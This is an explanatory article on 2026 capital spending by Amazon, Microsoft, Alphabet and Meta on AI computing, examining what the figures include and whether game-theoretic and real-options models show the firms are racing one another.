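# Capital spending on AI computing as evidence of a race

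## How much is being spent on AI computing, and what the figures count

Capital spending on AI computing is the money that companies and governments put into the data centres, chips and power equipment behind artificial intelligence. Most of the visible spending comes from a few American technology companies. Four of them, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital investment of all kinds in 2026, close to three times what they spent in 2024. People often cite sums like these as proof that firms, or countries, are racing one another. How strong that proof is depends partly on what the companies bought. The total is hard to interpret because it includes Amazon's warehouses and satellites and leaves out roughly a trillion dollars of contracts and leases that Alphabet alone has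 signed.

### What the money buys

Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on assets that a company will use for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A data centre needs land and a building shell, then transformers, backup generators and cooling plant, and finally racks of servers, which hold the processors and memory, and the switches and cables that connect them. Together these provide compute, the capacity to train AI models and run them for users. Companies that run data centres on the largest scale are called hyperscalers. The usual list is the four above plus Oracle. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds SpaceX.

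More of the money goes into machines than into buildings. Alphabet said on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the other 35% to data centres (excerpted in Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The equipment generally has a useful life of six years, and the data centres have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex that quarter on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). A year earlier the share was half, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

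Accountants treat these purchases differently from running costs. Electricity, salaries, repairs and most rent are operating costs, which reduce profit in the period when the company incurs them. Servers are assets, so their cost is spread over their useful life as depreciation. A company that buys $6 billion of servers with a six-year life records $1 billion of depreciation in each of the six years. When spending rises quickly, much of its effect on profit therefore comes later. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, up 114% from a year earlier, while its depreciation was $8.4 billion, up 49% (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

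Free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex, removes the lag. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the quarter and its capex was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, even though it reported a profit of $26.2 billion. Profit deducts only the cost of equipment used up during the quarter, while free cash flow deducts the cost of everything bought. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow that quarter.

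### Why companies want more compute

More compute has so far tended to yield more capable models, and researchers call the regularity behind this a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly as training compute rose, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. On that formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been dividing their compute poorly between model size and training text. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on more text, beat one four times as large that had used the same compute. Loss does not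 directly measure ability, and the formula does not predict which skill will appear when, but lower loss has gone together with better results on a wide range of tasks. Developers have since found further gains by letting a model compute for longer on each question. A developer who wants repeated improvements of the same size has to multiply compute each time, so spending multiplies too unless chips and algorithms improve fast enough to compensate.

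### The four companies in 2026

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's quarterly tally.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change on the year | Company's forecast for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
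| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $210.2 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

The companies' own accounts are consistent with this. For the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion. The difference is its spending on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, which was $210.7 billion, up from $115.9 billion in the previous twelve months. Alphabet reported spending $132 billion in the first three quarters, so it would need to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth to meet its forecast. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September and would need to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast, compared with a record $34.9 billion in the third.

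So the annual total is still partly a prediction, and such predictions can be wrong. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter, but the actual figure was $45.2 billion, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. The company again expects more than $50 billion next quarter, and about $170 billion for all of 2026, according to 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*.

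The companies have so far given no figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the companies are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars that year. That would be a little under 40% more than the 2026 forecasts, which is slower growth than in 2026. This is one analyst's extrapolation, and no company has endorsed it.

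The four companies define capex differently. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter, and Amazon's forecast of $220 billion is for cash spending. The two quarterly figures differ by less than 4%, which doesn't affect the order of magnitude. Meta's forecast includes the principal it repays on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Microsoft also includes finance leases, and its cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than the 30% in the table. The company attributed the gap to the delay between receiving goods and paying for them, and to a smaller share of leases, as 财联社 reports. Definitions matter more when comparing growth rates. Microsoft's spending appears to grow more slowly than that of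 the other three partly because of how capex is defined and partly because outside suppliers delivered late.

### How quickly the spending grew

Alphabet's capital spending is the clearest single series because the company reports purchases of property and equipment on the same basis every year. The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from its annual reports. The 2024 figure comes from Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and the 2025 figure is calculated from the quarterly amounts and growth rates Alphabet has published since.

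| Year | Alphabet's capex | Change on the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $22 billion | |
| 2021 | $25 billion | +11% |
| 2022 | $31 billion | +28% |
| 2023 | $32 billion | +2% |
| 2024 | $53 billion | +63% |
| 2025 | $91 billion | +74% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $195–205 billion | +113% to +124% |

Alphabet's capital spending grew by about 13% a year between 2020 and 2023, a respectable rate for a large company but not one that suggests a race. It then rose by more than half in 2024 and by nearly three-quarters in 2025, and should more than double in 2026. The growth rate is rising even as the base gets larger. The acceleration began about a year after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and spending was almost flat in 2023.

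The other companies followed a similar path in the later years. Amazon's capex was $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so its plan for 2026 means growth of about 70%. The four companies together spent around $250 billion in all of 2024, and Fitzgerald's total for the third quarter of 2026 is 84% of that. They have spent a little over $2 trillion on capex in their entire histories, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Klein's group of six, which adds Oracle and SpaceX, has raised its quarterly capex sevenfold since the end of 2022 and threefold since the start of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the six were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year.

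Spending has also risen relative to the American economy, but less steeply. Klein puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells at 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio was stable from 2009 to 2024, averaging 1.3%. This measure covers every American business that buys a laptop or a router, so 2.5% overstates spending on AI. The increase of 1.2 percentage points over the old average is a better guide to the size of the boom, provided that ordinary computer purchases have kept to their earlier trend. Neither figure measures how much the boom adds to output, because much of the equipment is imported and imports do not count as American production. The figures are also not directly comparable with the hyperscalers' capex totals, which are worldwide and include things other than computers and data centres.

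### What the total includes besides AI

Amazon is the main example of a company whose total includes more than AI computing. Its $220 billion for 2026 covers robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes, and the company also builds and equips warehouses and a delivery network. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of the third quarter's $78.7 billion, or about 65%, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division, which rents computing to other firms. The text beside those figures gives the share as "over 73%", which does not match them. The remaining $27.6 billion went to the rest of Amazon. The growth rates for AWS and the whole company imply that this part was about two and a half times as large as a year earlier, so it grew faster than the cloud part.

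Some of Amazon's spending outside the cloud division may well be for AI. The company wrote that the rise in its purchases over the twelve months to September "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". But the cloud division also buys ordinary servers for storage and databases that have little to do with AI. Roughly two-thirds of Amazon's capex seems to be for cloud computing, most of which is probably for AI, and the rest seems to be mixed. If the recent quarterly rate of non-cloud spending were typical, the four-company total would include around $100 billion a year that is not data-centre spending.

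Higher prices also raise the total. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that its spending on chips included higher costs for memory and storage, 陆 reports, and Klein describes a tight supply of both processors and memory. When memory prices rise, a company can spend more without getting more compute. The dollar figures therefore overstate the growth in compute to the extent that component prices have risen, and would understate it if each new generation of chips delivered more compute per dollar. An argument about how much capacity rivals are adding should rest on the number of chips or the amount of electrical power, since capex is only a proxy for these.

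### What the total leaves out

Capex excludes assets that a company has committed to buy but not yet acquired. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its expected capex for the year. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet begun, and had agreed to guarantee up to $98.5 billion that other firms owe on data centres and power equipment. Under some of these guarantees, Google pays the data centre's bills if the tenant fails to.

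None of these sums can simply be added to the capex total. A commitment to buy servers becomes capex when the servers arrive, so adding the $924 billion to the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 would count some equipment twice. Commitments to buy electricity will become operating costs, and a guarantee costs nothing if the tenant pays. The contracts also include video rights, presumably for YouTube. The commitments are evidence of Alphabet's plans over a longer period than the capex figure, which covers a single year. Some of them run past 2031, but an unknown share of them is unrelated to AI.

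Some of Alphabet's chips are never counted in its capex. Alphabet designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and now sells complete TPU systems to other companies. Hardware it holds for sale counts as inventory, not capex. Rijo found that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. Alphabet did not explain the increase in its earnings release, but management linked inventory to the sale of TPU systems on the call with investors. The buyer records the capex, and may be a company outside the four.

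Joint ventures also move spending off the books. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Its share is therefore about $8 billion, and other investors put up the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will rent the finished campuses, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even the 20% will appear in Meta's reported capex. If Meta had built the same campuses alone, it would have had the same compute, but the whole $41 billion would have gone through its capex during construction. Differences in capex between Meta and a rival that owns its buildings outright therefore reflect financing choices as well as how much each company is building.

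Microsoft rents part of its capacity from specialist AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN. These companies buy chips and build data centres with their own money, so the spending counts as their capex. But when Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, it blamed late deliveries of third-party capacity, which suggests that its own capex also includes some rented capacity, most likely as finance leases.

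Including the AI developers' spending, by contrast, risks counting too much. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent most of their compute from the hyperscalers. This rent is an operating cost that pays for machines already included in the hyperscalers' capex, so adding the two would count the same data centre twice. But both companies are now preparing to build. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned share listing that it was developing its own data-centre infrastructure and expected its capital expenditure "to increase significantly", as Klein quotes it. Equipment that the developers buy for themselves will be new spending that no hyperscaler reports. The four-company total also omits Oracle, SpaceX, every Chinese company and every government, along with most of Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025.

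## What it would mean to call the spending a race

Whether companies are racing depends on what each would have spent on AI if the others had held back. Growth in spending is not enough to show this, because a company may double its spending when it expects twice as many customers, and it would then do so with or without a rival. Writers on AI spending nevertheless often infer a race from its growth. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), for example, finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft substantially increased their AI-related capex from 2023, and describes the change as "signaling the opening of an AI infrastructure race".

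A company is racing strategically if it builds more, or sooner, than it would if its rivals were not building. Amazon, for example, is racing if it is building more or sooner than it would if Microsoft, Alphabet and the rest had stopped. Nobody can observe what Amazon would do in that case, so any estimate of it is always an inference.

A company's annual capital spending depends on how fast it builds as well as how much it builds. Suppose a company wants $400 billion of data centres. It would spend $50 billion a year if it built them over eight years, and $100 billion a year if it built them over four. One year's figure therefore cannot show whether a company wants more data centres or wants the same ones earlier.

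### Growth, competition, optimism and herding

Rapid growth is the easiest of these to tell apart from racing. An electricity utility with a legal monopoly may double its capacity because its town is growing, and it has no one to race. The amount spent is not a good test either. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) objected that military spending on AI was far too small to be called an "arms race". That is a fair objection to the use of "arms race", which has its own traditional meaning. Under the definition used here, though, two small companies could race while spending a few million dollars, and a monopolist could spend hundreds of billions without racing.

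Ordinary competition is harder to distinguish from a race, because rivals do affect how much each firm builds. But they often lead each firm to build less, and competition can raise an industry's total without any firm racing. Suppose that capacity costs nothing to build and that each unit sells for $120 minus one dollar for every unit on the market. A firm with the market to itself does best with 60 units, since building more would lower the price of everything it sells by too much. If two firms compete, each does best with 40 units when the other has 40. Together they build 80 units, but neither is racing, because each builds less than it would alone.

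Under the shared optimism explanation, firms spend alike because each independently expects large returns. They all saw ChatGPT's success and can read the research on scaling laws, so they could reach the same conclusion in the same year without watching one another. An optimistic firm would keep building if its rivals stopped, and might build more, since it could hope to serve their customers too.

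Herding is copying others' investment, either because a firm treats their choices as information or because failing together is safer for managers. It meets the current definition of racing, since a herding firm would also build less if its rivals stopped, but the reason is different. When Amazon sees Microsoft building and concludes that Microsoft must know something about demand, Amazon's beliefs change, but the amount a data centre would earn for Amazon does not. A manager who copies rivals to protect their own job may do nothing for the company's profit. The counterfactual should therefore assume that the firm keeps its present beliefs about AI and that its managers care about its profit. The definition then covers only cases in which rivals' building makes the firm's own building more valuable or makes delay more costly. One such case is preemption, in which a firm invests early to secure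 an advantage before a rival can.

A company can have all of these motives at once. The useful question is how much less companies would spend if they had no rivals.

### The only AI company in the world

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* presents a thought experiment in which the reader knows for certain that AI will be as transformational as the internet and controls the only AI company in the world. The essay's answer to how fast that company should build is "You would take your time." The company would wait for some AI revenue, see how liquid cooling performs and alter its designs, and put new power plants in the right places. It would not commit to several years of capex at once, because models change and data centres have to change with them.

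The essay concludes that the dispute over capex is about the speed of the spending, not its size. It argues that people who believe in AI can also think the building is excessive, though commentators tend to assume that only sceptics would. Believers have an extra reason to wait, because the faster AI improves, the sooner today's clusters of chips go out of date. On this account, the cloud companies are hurrying partly because of one another. They have a cloud market worth $250 billion to defend. Each escalation by Microsoft or Amazon gives the other a motive to escalate, and a company that waits may find that someone else has taken the land, power and labour.

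David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, wrote the essay, according to the firm's series page for *AI's $600B Question*. It was public by 28 July 2024, when the blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted from it, and a week later Cahn discussed the same subject in a podcast, 20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024). Sequoia has an interest in the matter as a venture capital firm, and the essay itself describes the cloud companies' building as effectively a subsidy for start-ups, which can expect cheaper AI services while others carry much of the risk. In 2024, Cahn was explaining a boom about a third the size of the one planned for 2026. The essay contains no measurements, and its central step is Cahn's belief about what the sole company would do.

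That belief is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how much demand already exists. Suppose a data centre costs 60 and waiting a year would save 10 through better chips and designs. A company with no rivals should wait if the data centre would earn only 5 in that year, but build now if it would earn 20.

It is also unclear whether a sole owner would want less compute. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic model of AI growth and renewable energy, finds that competition can reduce a developer's private return on extra capability, and that a dominant developer has stronger incentives to expand compute. The result is theoretical and concerns the amount of compute more than the timing. But anyone who assumes that a sole owner would build less has to explain why this mechanism is weak.

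The thought experiment also makes two changes at once, removing the rivals' data centres and giving the remaining company all of their customers. In the capacity example above, the sole firm built 60 units, while a competitor built 40. Cahn's question is therefore closer to "What would the whole industry build under one owner?" than to "What would Amazon build if Microsoft stopped?"

Speed is also hard to judge in practice. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn later predicted that many data-centre projects would fall behind schedule that year, and Microsoft has blamed late deliveries for part of its lower spending. A company in a hurry may finish no sooner than one taking its time if it has to wait for equipment, so order dates are probably a better guide to haste than completion dates.

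### The argument from spending to racing

The argument under test has two premises:

1. Companies are spending more on AI computing than expected returns justify.
2. Rivalry explains the excess better than the alternatives do.

The conclusion is that the companies are racing. Investors often assert something like premise 2. For instance, in *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, Eiswert (2026) describes the spending as more a competitive necessity than a discretionary boom. He adds that the option value of staying in the race helps explain why spending can persist while people debate the near-term economics.

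Premise 1 cannot establish a race on its own, because firms might overspend through a shared mistake or herding. Refuting it would not rule out a race either. If every AI data centre were profitable, there would be no obvious overspending, but rivalry could still have led firms to build two years sooner than they otherwise would have.

The larger problem is that "expected returns" can mean two things, which can have opposite signs. One is the industry's return, which is what all the firms together expect to gain from all their spending. The other is a single firm's return, which is what that firm expects to gain by building rather than standing still while its rivals build.

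### Two firms that each spend 60

In this example, two firms each decide, at the same time, whether to spend 60 on a data centre. In a contested market, they compete largely for the same customers. In separate markets, each has its own customers, and the other's decision does not affect its profit. The figures below are each firm's profit after paying for any data centre it builds.

| What the firms do | Contested market | Joint profit | Separate markets | Joint profit |
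| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither builds | 100 and 100 | 200 | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| Only one builds | 120 for the builder, 20 for the other | 140 | 140 for the builder, 100 for the other | 240 |
| Both build | 70 and 70 | 140 | 140 and 140 | 280 |

In the contested market, if a firm's rival builds, the firm gets 70 by building and 20 by not building. If the rival does not build, the firm gets 120 by building and 100 by not building. Each firm should therefore build either way, and both end up with 70 when they could have had 100 if neither had built. In separate markets, a firm gets 140 by building and 100 by not building, whatever its rival does, so both build there too.

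The two firms spend 60 each, or 120 in total, whether they serve separate markets or compete in a contested one, so an outsider who looks only at capex cannot distinguish the two cases. A single owner of both firms would build both data centres if the markets were separate, raising joint profit from 200 to 280, but would build neither in the contested market and keep the 200.

The contested market also shows why the ambiguity in premise 1 matters. The industry spends 120 and its joint profit falls by 60, yet a firm whose rival builds ends up 50 better off by spending 60 than by not building. Each firm's own expected return therefore justifies spending that the industry's expected return does not. So premise 1 must refer to the industry's return if it is to support a claim of racing among firms that know what they are doing. If a company spends more than its own expected return justifies,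 given that its rivals build, rivalry for profit does not explain the excess. The likelier explanations are an error or managers with other aims.

Expected returns also differ from the returns that firms eventually get. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares training AI models to educating people. In its model, firms have an incentive in advance to overinvest in their AI models to stay ahead, and for most of them the investment does not pay off. Such losses would be consistent with either sensible bets by every firm or overoptimism, so a crash would not by itself show that there had been a race.

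### The prisoner's dilemma and what it assumes

The contested market is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better with one choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made that choice. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) uses this game to explain AI spending, scoring the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both firms invest heavily, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 3. A firm that invests alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. These scores have the same order as the contested market's payoffs of 70, 100, 120 and 20. Each firm does better by investing whatever its rival does, so rational firms overinvest together even if they all privately suspect they are doing so.

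This neat explanation depends on the order of the scores, which Goswami assumes and does not measure. The most questionable assumption is that the firms would earn more if nobody invested than if everybody did. That holds only if AI data centres mainly shift profit from one company to another, or add too little new revenue to cover their cost. If they add enough, both firms prefer that both build, and there is no dilemma. The dilemma also requires that being left behind be worse than sharing a crowded market. Goswami imagines a platform becoming obsolete over five to ten years, but that may be too gloomy for a company that could rent computing or license a model later.

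The restriction to two players is also a problem. Goswami writes that if neither firm invests, both preserve their capital but become "strategically irrelevant in long run". That seems possible only if a third party invests, in which case two firms that hold back do not get the comfortable outcome shown in the matrix.

Goswami adds two reservations. The first is that companies' choices affect one another's options, because a rival's lead makes talent and equipment scarcer and raises the cost of catching up. The second is that the reward for heavy investment falls if further scaling yields smaller gains in capability. A further limitation is that the matrix has only one round. Real companies decide every quarter and can read each other's capex figures, so each might hold back for as long as the other does. Models of repeated choice allow for this kind of response. One example is Fudenberg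 and Koh's two-firm research race, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes.

There is an awkward consequence for the word "racing". In the dilemma each firm builds even if its rival stands still, so by the strict definition it is not racing. What attracts it is business stealing, the part of a firm's gain that is its rivals' loss. A rival's building does strengthen the motive, since the gain from building is 20 when the rival stands still and 50 when it builds. Whether this changes the decision depends on the cost. Suppose the firms' receipts stay as they were in the contested market and only the price of a data centre varies:

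| Cost of a data centre | What each firm does | What a single owner would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 30 | Builds, whatever the rival does | Build both |
| 30 to 80 | Builds, whatever the rival does | Build neither |
| 80 to 110 | Builds only if the rival builds | Build neither |
| Above 110 | Does not build | Build neither |

At a cost of 90, for example, a firm that builds alone gets 90, less than the 100 it gets if both firms hold back. But if its rival builds, it gets 40 by building and 20 by holding back. Both may hold back or both may build, depending on what each expects the other to do. This is strategic racing in the strict sense, and it is closer to Cahn's picture of Amazon escalating because Microsoft did. An observer could distinguish the two situations by what a firm does when its rival cuts back, since it keeps building at a cost of 60 but stops at 90.

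Rivalry causes the excess spending at both costs, so premise 2 could be true at either. Treating the decision to build as a yes-or-no choice also leaves out some racing, because a firm that would build anyway might still build a larger data centre, or start a year earlier, once it saw its rival begin.

### Two benchmarks for the industry's total

The single-owner benchmark is what one owner would spend if they controlled the whole industry and maximised its profit. The planner benchmark is what someone would spend if they counted every benefit and harm to society. Spending above the single-owner benchmark means the companies are competing away some of their joint profit. This is bad for their shareholders but may be good for everyone else.

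A single owner ignores any benefit that customers do not pay for. In the contested market with a cost of 60, joint profit falls by 60 when both firms build. If customers gain 90 beyond what they pay, through lower prices and better services, society is 30 better off and a planner would prefer both firms to build. The industry would then be above the single-owner benchmark, but it could still be below the planner benchmark if a third data centre were worth having. But if the two data centres also impose costs of 50 on other people, for instance through higher electricity bills, society is 20 worse off and the planner would prefer that neither firm built.

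Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, calculated versions of both benchmarks for AI model releases. They first estimated how buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models, respond to capability and price. They then modelled two equal developers, each of which every month either pays a fixed cost to release a new version or lets its current one age. The table gives the number of releases per developer per year. The cartel maximises the two developers' joint profit, so it corresponds to the single owner. Where the planner has two figures, they come from two estimates of how sensitive buyers are to price.

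| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Cartel | Rivals | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 6 or 12 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 or 4 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 or 4 |

In every row of the table, rivals release more models than the cartel but far fewer than the planner. For costs between 1% and 3%, the rivals' strategies never settle, so no comparison is possible. The result concerns model releases and may not hold for data centres. Zhang and colleagues' planner also counts only developers' profits and buyers' benefits, leaving out pollution, accidents and any other harm to third parties. Someone who thinks those harms are large could accept every number in the table and still hold that developers release too often.

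Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, studied markets in which every firm pays a fixed set-up cost before it can sell anything. A newcomer gains some of its sales by taking them from existing firms. Society gains much less from those sales, because the other firms now produce less. In one example with identical products, three firms would be best for society, but seven enter. Where products differ, a newcomer also gives customers variety that it cannot fully charge for, and this benefit can outweigh the effect of taking sales from rivals, so that too few firms enter. Whether AI companies are spending more or less than a planner would therefore depends partly on how much they duplicate one another's models and services. They could be building too much or too little whether or not they are racing.

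### Evidence as a ratio

The two-firm example has a lesson for the use of evidence. Both firms build in the contested market and both build in separate markets, so the sight of two new data centres is no help in telling which market one is looking at. An observation supports racing over shared optimism only to the extent that it is more probable if the firms are racing. The likelihood ratio measures this:

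likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under racing ÷ probability of the observation under shared optimism

To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two explanations. Suppose someone considers racing and shared optimism equally likely (odds of 1 to 1), then learns that capex has nearly doubled in a year. The percentages in this example are made up. If the increase had a 90% chance of happening under racing and an 80% chance under shared optimism, the ratio is 1.125, and the probability of racing rises from 50% to about 53%. An observation with a 60% chance under racing and a 20% chance under shared optimism has a ratio of 3 and would raise the probability to 75%. The second observation is much stronger evidence of racing, although it is less probable under both explanations. Even a very large increase in spending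 can be very weak evidence of racing if both explanations predict it about equally well.

The likelihood ratio compares only the explanations included in it. If Amazon raises its budget a month after Microsoft does, that may be more probable under racing than under independent optimism, but herding would also make it likely. More than one explanation can also be true, in which case it is better to compare specific claims about how much rivalry affects spending, for instance that capex would be at least a fifth lower if rivals were not building, or that it would be about the same.

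Treating the capex increases at the four companies as independent would also count some of the same evidence several times, because the companies read the same research, buy from many of the same suppliers and pay the same higher prices for memory. Once one of them has sharply raised its spending, similar increases at the other three are less surprising under either explanation, so they should count for much less than three independent observations. If the four increases were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the combined ratio would be 1.6 and the probability of racing would rise from 50% to 62%. Because they overlap, it should rise by less.

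## Why a firm may build more or sooner because rivals are building

Economists have described several reasons a firm may gain more from building, or lose more by waiting, when its rivals build. Each depends on certain conditions, and AI computing meets some of these much more fully than others.

### The value of waiting

A firm with no rivals often does best to delay an investment that is already profitable. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth $1,100, a gain of $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. Waiting gives up a year's income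 but lets the firm avoid an irreversible investment that would lose money if the price fell. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost income would outweigh that benefit, and the firm should build at once.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a more general version of the problem. A data centre costs I and would be worth V if the firm built it today. V changes unpredictably. It grows on average at a rate α a year, and its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm chooses a trigger value, V*, and builds when V first reaches it, gaining V* − I. A higher trigger means a larger gain but a longer wait, and the firm discounts future money at a rate ρ.

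A dollar that arrives when V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^b today. The exponent b measures how costly it is to move the trigger further away: if the firm raises V* by 1%, the dollar loses about b% of its present value. It is the solution greater than 1 of this equation:

½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = ρ

The option to build is therefore worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^b. Raising the trigger by a dollar increases the first factor by a proportion 1/(V* − I) and reduces the second by a proportion b/V*. At the best trigger the two effects balance, which gives:

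V* = I × b/(b − 1)

With no drift, 30% volatility and a 10% discount rate, b(b − 1) is 0.2/0.09, or 2.22. That makes b about 2.07 and the multiple b/(b − 1) about 1.93, so a firm with no rivals should wait until the data centre is worth nearly twice what it costs. The multiple is 1.56 if volatility is 20% and 2.38 if it is 40%. The published version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also reports that at reasonable parameter values a firm does best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

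### When a rival can get there first

Waiting is riskier when a firm has a rival, because the opportunity may disappear. McDonald and Siegel model this as a constant chance that V drops to zero before the firm builds, which has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. In the example above, a 10% annual chance lowers the multiple from 1.93 to 1.60, and a 50% annual chance lowers it to 1.31.

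Real rivals choose when to move, and each will try to move just before the other. Suppose that two firms both plan to build once a project is worth 1.93 times its cost, and that whoever comes second gets nothing. Either firm would do better to build at 1.92. The other would then prefer 1.91, and so on until the multiple is close to 1, where coming first is worth no more than coming second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) set out this logic in the original paper on preemption, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. They found that the threat of preemption equalises the gains of two firms. The result does not extend to larger groups, and the AI industry has more than two firms.

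Preemption can explain why a firm builds early, but not why it would build at an expected loss. Even at a multiple of 1, the firm expects to recover its cost, but it gives up the option to wait, which at that point is worth about 24% of the data centre's cost in the example. A single owner of the industry would have kept that option, so the industry can do worse than it would under one owner even if every data centre breaks even.

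AI computing only partly meets the conditions for preemption. The first condition is that the investment be irreversible. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which the owner could sell only to another steel company and would gain little by selling when the steel industry was doing badly. A data centre is similar if demand for AI falls everywhere, but if only its owner's AI products fail, the owner can rent the machines to somebody else.

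The second condition is that rivals make waiting costly, though waiting can also be costly without them. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a 2026 analysis of how to power American data centres, uses the term "speed premium" for the value of having compute earlier, and counts the computing output the owner forgoes in each month of construction. Having compute earlier would also be valuable to a monopolist with customers waiting. In Pindyck's version of the waiting problem, a single number represents the cost of delay, and he notes that it could reflect competitors' expansion or simply the cash the project would bring in. An outsider who sees a firm build at a low multiple therefore cannot tell which of the two led it to build.

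The third condition is that coming second is much worse than coming first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can adopt the technology late, at the date that suits them jointly. Coming second may also have advantages, since the later firm can learn from the first firm's mistakes and buy better chips. An earlier paper, *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), described the basic trade-off between adopting first, which brings profits at a rival's expense, and waiting, which lowers the cost of adoption.

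Hyperscalers also invest repeatedly, whereas the simplest models allow each firm one investment. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that can keep adding capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate, then in the only equilibrium both firms invest together at the socially optimal date. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies similar models to the development of artificial general intelligence, also describes conditions in which waiting is so valuable that the threat of a rival does not make firms invest sooner. So the presence of a rival, even one that could invest first, does not prove that a firm is investing sooner because of it.

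### Contests for a prize

Firms may also spend more, and not only sooner, because they are competing for a prize. In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y has an expected profit of:

prize × x/(x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so it keeps spending until the prize multiplied by that amount equals one dollar. If n identical firms all do this, their combined spending is:

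total = prize × (n − 1)/n

Four firms competing for a prize of $1 trillion would spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion together. That total is close to the $720–740 billion that the four American companies expect to spend in 2026, but the match is not evidence for the model, because I chose the prize freely and some prize would fit any total. A prize of $500 billion would have given $375 billion, and a prize of about $973 billion would have matched the middle of the forecast. Testing the model would require an estimate of the prize that did not come from the spending itself.

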